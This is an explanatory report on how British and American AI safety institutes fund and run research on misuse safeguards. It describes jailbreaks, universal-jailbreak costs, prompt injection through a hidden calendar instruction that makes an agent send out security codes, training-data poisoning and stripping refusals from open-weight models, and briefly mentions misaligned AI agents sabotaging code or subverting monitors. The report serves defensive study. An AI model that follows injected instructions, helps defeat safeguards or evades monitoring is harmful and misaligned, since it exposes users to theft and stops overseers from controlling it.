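# Government AI safety institute grants and contracts for research on AI safeguards

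## Why do governments pay outsiders to study AI safeguards?

Government AI safety institutes are public bodies that test advanced AI models, study the harm those models could do, and advise officials and developers on how to address it. Since 2024 governments have also paid universities, non-profits and companies to work on safeguards, the technical measures meant to stop people from misusing an AI system or taking control of it. The money funds attacks on safeguards, ways of measuring them, and work on building better ones. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has paid for outside research through grant programmes such as its Challenge Fund. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has worked more through agreements with companies.

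### Safeguards and the attacks on them

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write a text message that poses as a neighbour's bank and asks for the neighbour's password. The chatbot refuses because its developer trained it to refuse such requests. Refusal training is the most familiar safeguard. A developer may also add a monitoring classifier, a second model that reads the conversation and blocks or flags anything that looks harmful, and may limit who can use its most capable systems. Safeguards robustness means how well these measures hold when someone deliberately tries to defeat them. This differs from how well they work in ordinary use, because a chatbot that refuses every clumsy request for a fake bank message may still comply when a skilled attacker asks.

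A jailbreak is an input a user writes to make a model give help that its safeguards should have blocked. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, so the attacker doesn't need a new one for each request. In prompt injection, a third party attacks the user by hiding instructions in a web page, email or document, which the AI system reads and follows. This is called agent hijacking if the system can take actions, such as sending files. In data poisoning, an attacker plants material in a model's training data so that the finished model misbehaves.

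An open-weight model is one whose parameters are public, so anyone can run and alter it. Publishing the parameters makes many safeguards infeasible, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, because users can train the model not to refuse requests or study its inner workings to design attacks. Red teaming means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses before someone else does.

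### The British and American institutes

AISI began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, a small team that the British government made permanent on 2 November 2023, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. It was then called the AI Safety Institute and was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, replaced "Safety" with "Security". The UK government's press release that day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, tied the new name to chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, ruled out work on bias or freedom of speech, and announced a new team on criminal misuse. Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change, which suggests that the new name confirmed a direction the staff had already taken.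 The science department ceased to exist in 2026, and the AI Security Institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, the British government's central department.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) keeps government officials informed about what the newest models can do and how they might cause harm. Its main audiences are the rest of the British government, the US government and national security partners. It also acts as an outside tester for developers. Its staff try to break a model's safeguards, tell the company what they found and suggest fixes, as they did with early versions of Constitutional Classifiers, a monitoring system built by the AI company Anthropic. AISI has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to leading models.

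The American body sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. It began there as the US AI Safety Institute, which followed from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI (NIST, 2024). On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become CAISI. He complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would no longer face such limits (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025).

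It changed its name again in autumn 2026, after President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as described in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The duties listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* are almost word for word those of 2025. The centre is industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing. It writes guidance, signs voluntary agreements with developers, and leads unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks. Its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover tests before and after a model's release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A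 House committee did not advance a bill to put the centre into law until June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), so its legal footing is weaker than its duties might suggest.

### Four ways to buy an answer

A developer might plan to release a stronger model in six weeks, with a new monitoring classifier as a safeguard. An institute would then need to know whether an attacker can defeat the classifier. To find out, it could assign its own staff, hire a contractor, give a researcher a grant, or offer a prize.

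An institute's own staff can usually do the research fastest, because they choose the question themselves and can begin as soon as the developer gives them access. The institute can also keep the results internal, subject to whatever it has promised the developer, which matters when describing a successful attack would be dangerous. AISI keeps parts of its methods unpublished, and its research agenda leaves out the details of its work on dual-use science, meaning research that can serve both good and harmful ends. Staff can also publish only part of their work. For example, AISI released AgentHarm, a public set of tests for whether AI agents refuse harmful tasks, but kept some tasks private for testing models before release. However, few people can break a good classifier, and the institute also needs them to test every other model due for release.

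Under a contract, the institute sets the question and pays outsiders to help answer it. The specification might call for 200 hours of attacks by experienced red teamers, define what counts as a success, and require a confidential report. The contract also settles who owns the findings, and a sensible institute secures at least the right to use and share them. Work may start within days if the institute already has a supplier, whereas an open tender could easily take longer than the six weeks. A contractor investigates what the specification covers, so if the institute asked about text and the weakness lies in how the classifier handles images, the report may list no problems.

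With a grant, the institute gives up much of that control. It can announce an interest in monitoring classifiers, but the researcher proposes the project and largely directs it. Researchers normally expect to keep and publish their results, perhaps after a delay that lets the developer make repairs. The process is also too slow for the example. The stages that the AI Security Institute's *Grants* lists for its Challenge Fund add up to as much as ten weeks from application to funding decision, by which time the model would be on sale. The researcher may never get access to the real classifier and may have to build an imitation to study instead. A grant can deliver a more general answer, such as evidence that a type of classifier has a limit no adjustment will remove. That would still be useful when the next developer adopts the same design.

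A prize goes to whoever defeats the classifier first or best, and a bounty pays for each flaw that someone reports. The institute sets the target, leaves the method open and pays only for success. Once the rules are ready, answers can arrive within days, from people who would never fill in a grant application. The rules can oblige winners to hand over their method in confidence, but the organisers cannot make losing entrants forget what they learned, and an open contest tells the world which system is under test. The evidence is lopsided as well. A winning entry proves that the classifier can fail. If nobody wins, the classifier may be strong, or the prize may have been too small to tempt the people who could beat it. (AISI's Challenge Fund, despite its name, is a grant programme. It pays monthly in arrears as projects report on their milestones.)

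In practice, these categories overlap. CAISI has a joint research agreement with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, and the first benchmark appeared in October 2026, 20 months after the partnership was announced. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses. The arrangement let the government choose the subject, and Scale kept the questions private so that developers could not train their models on them. Scale tested about 30 models and found that they answered most questions even when they had identified the possible harmful use, which is a valuable result for an institute interested in refusal training.

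### Should the public pay?

A company that finds a flaw in its own classifier has little reason to tell anyone else about it, even though it will want to fix it. Disclosure embarrasses the company, helps attackers until the flaw is fixed, and lets rivals learn from its work for free. But what the rivals learn may be very valuable to their users. Economists make the same argument for public funding of research in general, and AISI applies a version of it when it asks Challenge Fund applicants for work that would not otherwise happen.

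Public money does not guarantee publication, though. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, says the American centre has stopped publishing its research. In August 2026 Congress began asking why the centre's reports on particular models had ceased. The centre still issues guidance, and in November it sought comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra help that a model gives its user (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). A grant-holder with the right to publish is harder to silence than a civil servant, which seems a better argument for paying outsiders than for government testing in general.

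The more common argument is that outsiders are independent of the developers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or buy from vendors they choose. Both institutes test models before release, so "entirely" is an overstatement. But the American centre does so under voluntary agreements, so it needs the companies' goodwill to keep its access and is not wholly independent of them. Governments also have their own interests. The Associated Press reported that officials had asked the American centre to report informally to a White House office, and that critics feared its findings could be softened to suit the industry. NIST's list of duties for the centre includes guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology,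 which is in tension with its job of finding fault with that technology.

Governments also pay outsiders because they lack enough expertise of their own. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tells job applicants in *Apply to join AISI* that it exists because governments need technical knowledge of AI close at hand. But even 100 specialists cannot cover machine learning, biology, chemistry, cyber-security and crime in depth. The American centre needs outside help more than AISI does but has less money to pay for it. The Associated Press put its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget.

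The main objection to paying outsiders is that the developers have the models, the records of how people use them and far more money. An outsider often works on an older or public model, sees none of the attacks that real users attempt, and can only recommend a fix that the company's own engineers could make the same afternoon. Public programmes also depend on the companies. In October 2026 HM Treasury set aside £100 million for a state laboratory on AI and biological threats, which OpenAI and Anthropic will support with up to £200 million in credits for the use of their models (*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The credits presumably cost the companies less than their face value, but the companies' nominal contribution could be twice the state's.

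This objection is strongest when the research concerns one company's product. If an institute wants to know whether a particular classifier works, it is fair to ask why the company that profits from the model should not pay for the test, provided that someone else picks the tester. The objection is much weaker when the research covers several developers, or when no developer has both the motive and the means to act. Open-weight models are the clearest example, because a company cannot recall one after releasing it. The AI Security Institute found that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Even a flawless safeguard on a closed model would therefore keep those abilities out of general circulation for only months, and research on protecting open models needs another source of funding.

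The table lists four of the British and American programmes, including a $6 million award from NIST to Carnegie Mellon University for a centre on testing AI. Most of them cover more than safeguards.

| Programme | Public body | Dates | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | AISI | Announced at the Seoul AI summit, May 2024; closed to applications | 20 projects |
| AI research centre at Carnegie Mellon University | NIST | Awarded 2024 | $6 million |
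| Joint research with Scale AI | CAISI | Announced February 2025; first benchmark October 2026 | One benchmark of 600 questions so far |
| Challenge Fund | AISI | Opened 5 March 2025 | £50,000 to £200,000 a project |

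## What does the UK institute need to learn when it tests safeguards?

By early 2025 AISI's staff could show that safeguards failed. They knew much less about how long a determined attacker would need, how much that time depended on the attacker's skill, and whether some kinds of attack had any good defence. AISI's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, a note from March 2025, divides the work on safeguards into three challenges: people who misuse a model that a company hosts, third parties who attack a system that somebody else is using, and people who misuse open-weight models. The attacker's access differs in each case and largely determines which safeguards are possible.

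### Misuse of hosted models

The attacker here is a user who wants help with something illegal, such as a cyber-attack, a biological weapon or a fraud. They use the model through a chat window or a programming interface and can't see its parameters. A few attackers have better access. An insider at the company may be able to bypass its controls, and a customer who pays to fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples) may be able to train away its refusals.

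A company that runs the model on its own computers has the widest choice of defences. It can train the model to refuse requests (which AISI calls a model-level safeguard), add monitors (system-level), limit access (access), and repair weaknesses quickly once someone finds them (maintenance).

Staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI) can attack refusal training and blocking monitors directly, so they can learn a good deal about both. It is harder to test how well a company maintains its safeguards. AISI's May 2025 research agenda listed two safeguards that needed better evaluations, rapid repair and asynchronous monitoring, in which a company reviews conversations after they happen. A short jailbreaking session reveals little about either, because rapid repair only matters once an attacker has found a way in, and delayed review only helps if the company catches the user before the harm is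 done. Yet these may be the safeguards that matter most in the long run. In the talk *Safeguards in 2025+*, Davies (2025), the head of AISI's safeguards team, said that preventing jailbreaks forever would probably be too hard, and that making malicious access difficult to sustain looked more tractable.

AISI also wants to know how much safeguards burden honest users. A monitor that blocked every question about viruses would be very robust, but virologists would stop using the product. In its agenda, AISI therefore asks for tests that measure expense and "user friction" as well as resistance to attack.

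Although open-weight models catch up within months, AISI argues that safeguards on the most capable models still create an "adaptation buffer". During this period, defenders know that a dangerous ability exists, but most attackers can't yet use it cheaply. Governments and companies can use the time to fix software or tighten controls on laboratory supplies, for example. The safeguards don't have to hold forever, but somebody has to know roughly how long they will hold.

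### Attacks by third parties

AISI's second challenge is prompt injection, in which the harmful instructions come from a third party rather than from the user or the model. Suppose an employee asks an AI agent to check tomorrow's meetings. An attacker has sent a calendar invitation with hidden instructions, and the agent follows them, searches the employee's account for security codes and sends them out. Davies used a very similar case to explain prompt injection. The attacker doesn't need an account with the AI company, only control of something the agent will read.

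Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. An attacker can also tamper with a model's parameters directly, which AISI calls model poisoning. The harms AISI lists for this group of attacks are leaks of sensitive information, agents that do large amounts of damage, and broad attacks that disable critical AI systems.

AISI's note lists four kinds of safeguard for hosted models and none for third-party attacks, which fairly reflects the field in 2025. Davies called work on these attacks "a much earlier field" that first needed good benchmarks, or standard sets of tests. Building them is laborious because a realistic test requires researchers to give an agent a mailbox, files and websites, put the attack somewhere plausible, and check whether the agent can still do its ordinary job with the defence on. In the meantime, Davies advised organisations to keep track of what their agents can do,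 since an attacker can't use an agent to steal money if it has no ability to send any.

AISI focused its first public bounty challenge on agent hijacking, partly to collect examples of attacks. In October 2025, it reported work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, suggesting that poisoning may be easier than researchers had believed. This result added urgency to the research agenda's earlier call for better ways to detect or limit poisoning.

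### Misuse of open-weight models

The possible harms here are the same as with a hosted model, but the attacker has a private copy that the developer can't monitor or fix. Only the safeguards built into the model remain, and AISI warned in August 2025 that users can remove them quickly and cheaply.

The best hope is a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge. Developers can filter harmful material out of the training data, or try "unlearning", which means training a finished model to lose a particular ability. Both are difficult to do without also removing useful knowledge, such as the rest of biology along with knowledge of a pathogen. The agenda calls for methods that remove one harmful capability and leave the rest intact, and it includes the question of whether feasible solutions exist at all. For hosted models, the debate is instead about how well the safeguards work.

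On 26 October 2026 AISI reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models, which are specialised tools for biologists, was effective and selective, but that its effects would not necessarily survive fine-tuning. This result meets the demand for a narrow method but leaves its durability uncertain, and it may not apply to general chatbots, which learn from far more varied text. The same day AISI published a test of whether coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools from limited published information. If they can, keeping such a tool's parameters private offers less protection than its developer might hope.

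If no technical safeguard holds, AISI falls back on what it calls societal resilience, which means helping society withstand people who misuse these models. In February 2025 Davies named hosted models and third-party attacks as his team's two main goals. He ranked open-weight models below them because progress there looked much more difficult. That is a reasonable way to assign a small team, but it also suggests that outside researchers with unusual ideas could have added most by working on open-weight models.

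### How a safeguard test runs

Suppose a developer gives AISI early access to a chatbot and asks whether its safeguards would stop criminals. The testers first decide what kind of attacker to test against, because a teenager and an organised gang call for different tests. To do this, they model the routes that different types of attacker might take, with help from AISI's specialists in subjects such as cyber-security.

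The testers then need a set of requests that the chatbot ought to refuse. For its work on crime, AISI and other parts of government wrote questions that were either openly harmful or dual-use. One published example is how to embezzle from a company without its auditors noticing. Staff repeated and reworded the questions to make a larger set. It is worth sending these requests on their own before trying any attacks, since AISI has found systems that answer some malicious requests directly.

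AISI then attacks the safeguards. Its in-house jailbreaking experts work by hand, and its automated processes imitate red teamers and can make far more attempts. An attack counts as a universal jailbreak only if it works across most of the set.

There are usually too many answers for people to grade, so in the crime tests a language model sorted each one as "Substantial, Unsubstantial, or Refusal". AISI acknowledged that the tests covered only text, gave the model a single chance to answer, and measured whether it complied. A confident but useless plan for embezzlement could therefore count as a success for the attacker. AISI has a stricter standard for its universal jailbreaks, which must produce answers almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

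The testers record how long the attack took, what it cost, how much expertise it needed, and whether they used a public jailbreak or had to invent one. They then report the weakness to the developer and help to fix it. Davies says in a later talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, that AISI did this with OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5.

Testers should test a safeguard again after a repair, because the repair may not work or may stop only the exact attack in the report. A safeguard can also weaken while the model stays the same, because outsiders keep discovering new attacks, a point AISI made in October 2024 about testing models after release. AISI also sometimes tests a version whose safeguards differ from those the public eventually gets, so the first result may not apply to the released product.

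### The evaluation principles

A test like this produces evidence, and someone still has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. In February 2025 AISI offered developers a procedure for that decision in *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, together with a template of questions to fill in. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the accompanying post, gives the five steps these names:

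1. "State Safeguard Requirements". The developer turns a rule for users into a claim about the system. A policy that forbids cyber-attacks becomes a requirement that safeguards must prevent users from carrying them out with the model. Ideally the developer also says which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes about them.
2. "Establish a Safeguards Plan". The developer lists its system, access and maintenance safeguards. Protection against theft of the model is outside the scope.
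3. "Document Evidence of Sufficiency". This can include red teaming, tests on existing sets of requests, and automated attacks. AISI wants third parties either to gather the evidence or to assess what the developer gathered.
4. "Establish a Plan for Regular Assessment". New jailbreaks appear, so a result from launch day goes out of date.
5. "Decide Whether the Evidence and Assessment Plan are Sufficient". The developer writes a justification, shows it to relevant outsiders for criticism, and perhaps publishes a redacted version.

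I think the first step is the most useful because it gives a red teamer a specific claim to disprove, unlike "We take cyber misuse seriously", which nobody can test. The weakness is that the developer both writes the requirement and decides whether it has met it. A company could set itself an easy target, follow all five steps honestly and still release a poorly defended model.

AISI recognised part of this problem. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which it published in May 2025, said that a key challenge remained after AISI's work on rigorous testing, and gave an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. To write one, a developer has to show why a result such as its red teamers needing seven hours means that few criminals will succeed, which requires knowing how real attackers compare with AISI's experts. The agenda's planned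 "human jailbreaking studies" were meant to help by measuring how people's background, training and collaboration affect their success.

### Hours to a universal jailbreak

AISI's main public results are in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which came out on 18 December 2025 according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested. Because every system failed, this pass-or-fail result is clear but not very informative.

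AISI compared how long it took to break the safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart, using requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed about 10 minutes for the earlier system and more than seven hours for the later one, roughly 40 times as long. AISI expected a novice to take far longer.

The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* described this as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. The comparison doesn't support a claim that strong. AISI didn't name the two systems, so readers can't tell whether they came from the same developer. The 10 minutes covered finding and applying an attack that was already public, whereas the seven hours included inventing a new one, so some of the difference is between looking something up and doing research. Forcing an expert to do research is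 still real progress, but I wouldn't put much weight on the number 40.

Differences within a single product can be almost as large. In Davies's talk, one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. So a developer can truthfully report strong safeguards against one type of request even if somebody has posted an easy jailbreak for another. In the same talk, recent models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to five hours to jailbreak. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, according to a summary of the talk.

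AISI's explanation is that robustness depends on how much effort companies put into it. It compared models' scores on a hard science test with how well they resisted attacks in a public competition, and found that capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). A more capable model may even be easier to attack if its monitor is less capable and misses content that the model can interpret. AISI therefore can't assume that the next model will be safer because it is more capable, and has to test each one.

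Davies called time to break "a pretty rough metric" and said AISI was working on better ones. The time depends on who is attacking, what they already know and which tools they have. In February 2026 AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When software does much of the searching for jailbreaks, hours of expert labour become a poor measure of difficulty, and the cost of computing may be a better one. AISI has said it aims to publish the trends report regularly, but its blog had announced no second edition by late October 2026, so the public has no later figures from AISI that are directly comparable.

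### What a dollar figure adds

In the most detailed later comparison, the research non-profit FAR.AI tested leading models in the summer of 2026. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. A computer assembled 1,000 at random, and an experienced red teamer designed the other 500. The targets were 360 requests, divided equally among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

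Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers tested attacks in stages. They first tried each attack on eight requests in a domain. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 new ones, and if it worked on at least half of those, they tried it on the domain's full set of 72. An attack that worked on at least 75% of the full set counted as a universal jailbreak.

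| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one for chemical threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $102 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $307 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

About 77% of the expert's attacks were universal in at least one domain against Grok 4.5, compared with 6% of the random attacks. The expert hadn't tailored the attacks to any particular model.

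The cost column estimates the average amount an attacker with FAR.AI's tools would spend on queries to find one universal jailbreak by random search. The attacker tries each combination on eight requests, drops it if fewer than half succeed, and otherwise runs about 100 tests to check that it is reliable. The estimate multiplies the price of a query by the number of queries per combination and the number of combinations needed, then corrects for jailbreaks that are near-copies of each other. An attacker who would accept a jailbreak for any one of the five domains would spend less, about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

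The average cost of finding a universal jailbreak is more informative than a pass or fail. If an attacker has $300 to spend on finding one for chemical threats, and every combination has the same small chance of working, the probability of success is roughly 1 − e^(−B/C), where B is the budget and C is the average cost. That probability is 95% against Grok 4.5, 62% against Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose average cost is $307, and about 2% against a model whose average cost is $14,200. A pass-or-fail test would give Grok and Gemini the same mark, and, judging by AISI's record of breaking everything it tests, a determined tester might well fail all four models. If Google DeepMind raised Gemini's average cost to $14,200, the attacker's chances would fall from 62% to 2%, but the model could still fail a test that checks only whether a universal jailbreak exists.

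The same arithmetic shows that a high price gives limited protection. If 100 people each spend $300 on separate searches against the $14,200 model, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 88%, and anyone who succeeds can post the result online for the others. Rapid repair therefore matters, but neither a pass-or-fail test nor a cost estimate measures it.

The dollar figures also depend heavily on the attacker's method. Without the cheap first screening, the chemical estimate rises from $102 to $719 for Grok 4.5 and from $307 to about $3,300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The figures also leave out the labour of building the toolkit. Timm and colleagues recommend using them to compare models, not as a market price for someone who lacks the tools.

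For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the $14,200 is a statistical lower bound. Even if three in every 1,000 random attacks worked, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none work in 1,000 tries, so a run of failures can't prove that the true rate is zero. More importantly, the leaderboard excludes attacks that adapt to the target's responses, such as AISI's Boundary Point Jailbreaking, because they are expensive to run on this scale. FAR.AI's finding of no successful attacks on these models, the two best defended, is therefore compatible with AISI's finding that determined experts get through. It shows that common attacks, which are what most people would try, no longer work on them.

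I am less sure about the results for biology, where random search found no universal jailbreaks in any of the four models. FAR.AI checked its automated graders against 600 answers that people had labelled. The graders rarely raised a false alarm, but they missed 24% of the true jailbreaks overall and 33% of those in biology. If those misses were spread evenly, a biological jailbreak that worked every time would score about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The misses are probably not that even, since the expert's attacks produced 10 universal biological jailbreaks against the older Grok 4.3. AISI also found biology to be unusually well defended. Still, the biology safeguards may look somewhat stronger than they are because the graders missed some jailbreaks. This hardly affects the ranking of the four models, because Claude and GPT also scored zero on cyber threats, where the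 graders missed only 11%.

FAR.AI also proposes a minimum standard, which AISI's principles don't include. No known or easily discovered version of these common attacks should reliably get a model to give dangerous help. A model can meet this standard and still be insecure, but the standard is the same for every company, and companies don't choose it themselves.

### What AISI told outside researchers

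AISI began by asking outsiders which problems mattered. On 8 August 2024 the AI Security Forum (2024) gathered about 180 people in Las Vegas, near the hacker conference DEF CON 32, and hosted several AISI workshops. AISI's *Academic Engagement* describes the resulting "problem book", a list of open research questions on the security of generative AI. The book covers four areas: flaws in the software that models run on, the risks of building models into other applications, malicious use of open models, and malicious use of closed models.

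AISI used the book to choose priorities for joint research with academics, and invited others to use it as a starting point. Three of the book's areas correspond fairly well to the challenges in the March 2025 note. The note does not list flaws in the underlying software as a separate challenge, perhaps because conventional security researchers already work on them.

Researchers who read the note and the May 2025 agenda would have had a decent idea of what to propose: realistic tests for agents, cheaper monitors, defences against poisoning, or filtering that survives fine-tuning. The Challenge Fund's priority areas gave applicants more guidance. But the agenda was a "snapshot in time", and AISI acknowledged leaving out sensitive work, including details of its research on dual-use science.

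Caution about publishing details is sensible here, but it limits what outsiders can learn about the area where safeguards have improved most. They can read that a biological jailbreak took seven hours, but without seeing the requests, the grading standard or the attack, they can't easily check the figure or design a defence against the same threat. FAR.AI partly addresses this problem by publishing a redacted report and offering the full version on request to governments, safety institutes, developers and established security researchers.

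## How did the Challenge Fund choose and pay for research?

AISI opened the Challenge Fund on 5 March 2025 with £5 million for outside research on AI security and safety. The fund offered universities and non-profits in any country £50,000 to £200,000 per project, and safeguards were one of its four priority areas. AISI has published the fund's terms and the main changes it made to them, but not a list of the winners, so the public can't tell how much of the £5 million went to safeguards or what the research found.

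### What £5 million could buy

£5 million would pay for 25 projects at the maximum grant of £200,000, 40 at the midpoint of £125,000, or 100 at the minimum of £50,000. An equal split among the four priority areas would give safeguards £1.25 million, enough for six projects at the maximum or 25 at the minimum. But the fund's grants page lists no reserved share for any area, so safeguards could have received much more or less than a quarter.

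The fund was worth about as much as NIST's $6 million award to a single centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Some research on safeguards is cheap. Based on FAR.AI's estimates of query costs, even a £50,000 grant could pay for many attacks on a poorly defended model and still go mostly towards researchers' time. Building a realistic test for agents or training a model on filtered data costs more. For projects like these, the AI Security Institute said it might be able to provide computing power or extra funding, case by case.

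The government presented the fund partly as economic policy. In the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, the minister for AI, Feryal Clark, said the fund would help AI raise productivity and strengthen public services. The stated criteria were closer to those of an ordinary research programme, as AISI would judge proposals on their potential impact and give priority to work that would not happen without the money.

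Companies were not eligible, so a commercial red-teaming firm needed another route to AISI funding, such as a contract. The notice on Contracts Finder (2025), the government's website for advertising public contracts, marks the fund as suitable for small and medium-sized businesses and unsuitable for voluntary, community and social enterprises, which is almost the reverse of the rule on AISI's own page. Officials probably had to fit a grant into a form meant for purchases, but a charity that found the fund through the notice could reasonably have decided not to apply.

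### The safeguards work that AISI invited

Business Wales' *Challenge Fund* lists the four priority areas as safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience. Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Control research looks for measures that keep a system safe even if alignment has failed and the system is trying to get round them.

AISI publicly described the safeguards area most clearly on 11 March 2025, six days after the fund launched, in a note setting out its three safeguards challenges. AISI said it had set up the fund to get as much good research as possible on problems like these. It wanted work to "understand, evaluate, and improve" safeguards, so a team could propose to attack them, measure them or build better ones.

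AISI's guide for applicants described the area more narrowly, as safeguards against the misuse of AI, according to UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches Challenge Fund*. Read literally, that description excludes prompt injection, since the user isn't misusing anything. The difference probably mattered little, because the note explicitly covered prompt injection and AISI welcomed proposals outside its priority areas.

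Safeguards are harder to separate from control. A company might use one monitor to look for users who want help with a cyber-attack, and another to look for signs that its own AI agent is sabotaging code. In its note, AISI classes the first as a safeguard and the second as control, since misuse safeguards "are not designed to resist intentional subversion by misaligned AIs". But the research can be much the same. For control, AISI asked how accurately people can audit behaviour that a monitor has flagged when they have little time. A company that reviews suspicious conversations after they happen would also need to know this. Research on open-weight models also overlaps with resilience, because AISI suggests either preventing their misuse or preparing society for it.

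A count of safeguards awards would therefore depend on how AISI labelled them, and researchers may have learned as much about misuse from some control awards as from safeguards awards.

### From expression of interest to decision

Suppose a university team wanted to study whether a model that had unlearned a dangerous skill could relearn it through fine-tuning. Under the fund's rules, the team would first send AISI a statement that it was eligible and an expression of interest, a short outline that included its budget. This spared both sides the work of a full application if the idea was unsuitable.

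AISI paired each shortlisted team with a research sponsor, who helped the team revise its proposal and complete the full application. AISI then decided which teams to fund. Each successful team signed a grant agreement that required it to report on its spending and progress and to meet AISI regularly.

The launch version of the grants page gave these times:

| Stage | Time allowed at launch |
|---|---|
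| Expression of interest to shortlist | Up to 12 weeks |
| Full application, written with a research sponsor | Typically 4 to 6 weeks |
| Full application to funding decision | Up to 12 weeks |
| Signed agreement to start of project | Up to 4 weeks |

The first three stages could take up to 30 weeks in total, so a team that applied on the first day might have waited until 1 October 2025 for an answer. The government promised in its press release that AISI would announce successful projects within 12 weeks, by 28 May, but AISI's timetable allowed 12 weeks for the shortlist alone.

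The thirty-week wait for funding was longer than the six months between the two systems that AISI compared in its trends report. If a team proposed to attack one company's classifier, the company could have replaced it before the team received the money. The slow timetable favoured questions that would outlast any one product, such as whether unlearning survives fine-tuning. A later version of the page listed a wait of ten weeks at most, which suits most academic work much better.

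### Who steers the research?

The research sponsor joined after the AI Security Institute (AISI) had shortlisted an idea and before it had decided whether to fund it. AISI described the sponsor's job as helping applicants refine and strengthen their proposals. This sets the Challenge Fund apart from a grant programme in which researchers write their proposals alone and reviewers accept or reject them.

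One argument for this arrangement is that outside researchers lack inside knowledge. An academic could easily spend a year on a question that AISI's staff had already answered in unpublished work, or build a test that a safeguards team could never run in the few weeks before a release. A sponsor can prevent this in one conversation, perhaps without revealing why. The sponsor can also help the results reach people who will use them. AISI told applicants that their research might feed into its tests of real models and its policy advice.

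Access is a weaker argument because AISI doesn't promise grantees access to developers' unreleased models or to records of how people misuse them. Its grants page says they can collaborate with AISI's experts and may get computing power. AISI gets its own access through voluntary agreements with companies, and may not be free to share it.

The case against sponsors is that applicants can hardly refuse their advice. The sponsor works for the body that awards the money, so a suggestion to drop one experiment and add another will sound like a condition even if the sponsor doesn't mean it as one. The grants page doesn't say whether sponsors take part in the final decision. If they do, they judge proposals they helped to write and may favour them. Even if sponsors have no part in the decision, applicants might still assume that their opinion counts.

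For many projects this would do little harm, because the applicant and the AISI sponsor want the same result. Both would want a cheaper monitor to work, for example. The conflict is sharper when the research might embarrass AISI, for instance by showing that its estimates of time to jailbreak depend mostly on which experts it hired. AISI should want that study, and a good sponsor would support it, but the applicant has an obvious reason to propose something less critical of AISI.

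Sponsors may also make the research less varied. For instance, if they applied the safeguards team's own priorities, they would have steered applicants away from open-weight models.

Ministers can also change what counts as relevant. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that a ministerial decision created AISI, without legislation, and argues that its mandate shifted twice in 15 months. "Twice" overstates it, since the second shift mostly made the first one official, but the underlying point is sound. For example, a team might have proposed testing whether monitors wrongly block harmless questions more often when the user writes in a particular dialect. This is research on safeguards, and it bears on AISI's interest in how much safeguards burden honest users. But it also looks like research on bias, which the government had ruled out of AISI's work three weeks before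 the fund opened, so a sponsor might well have advised the team to leave the dialects out.

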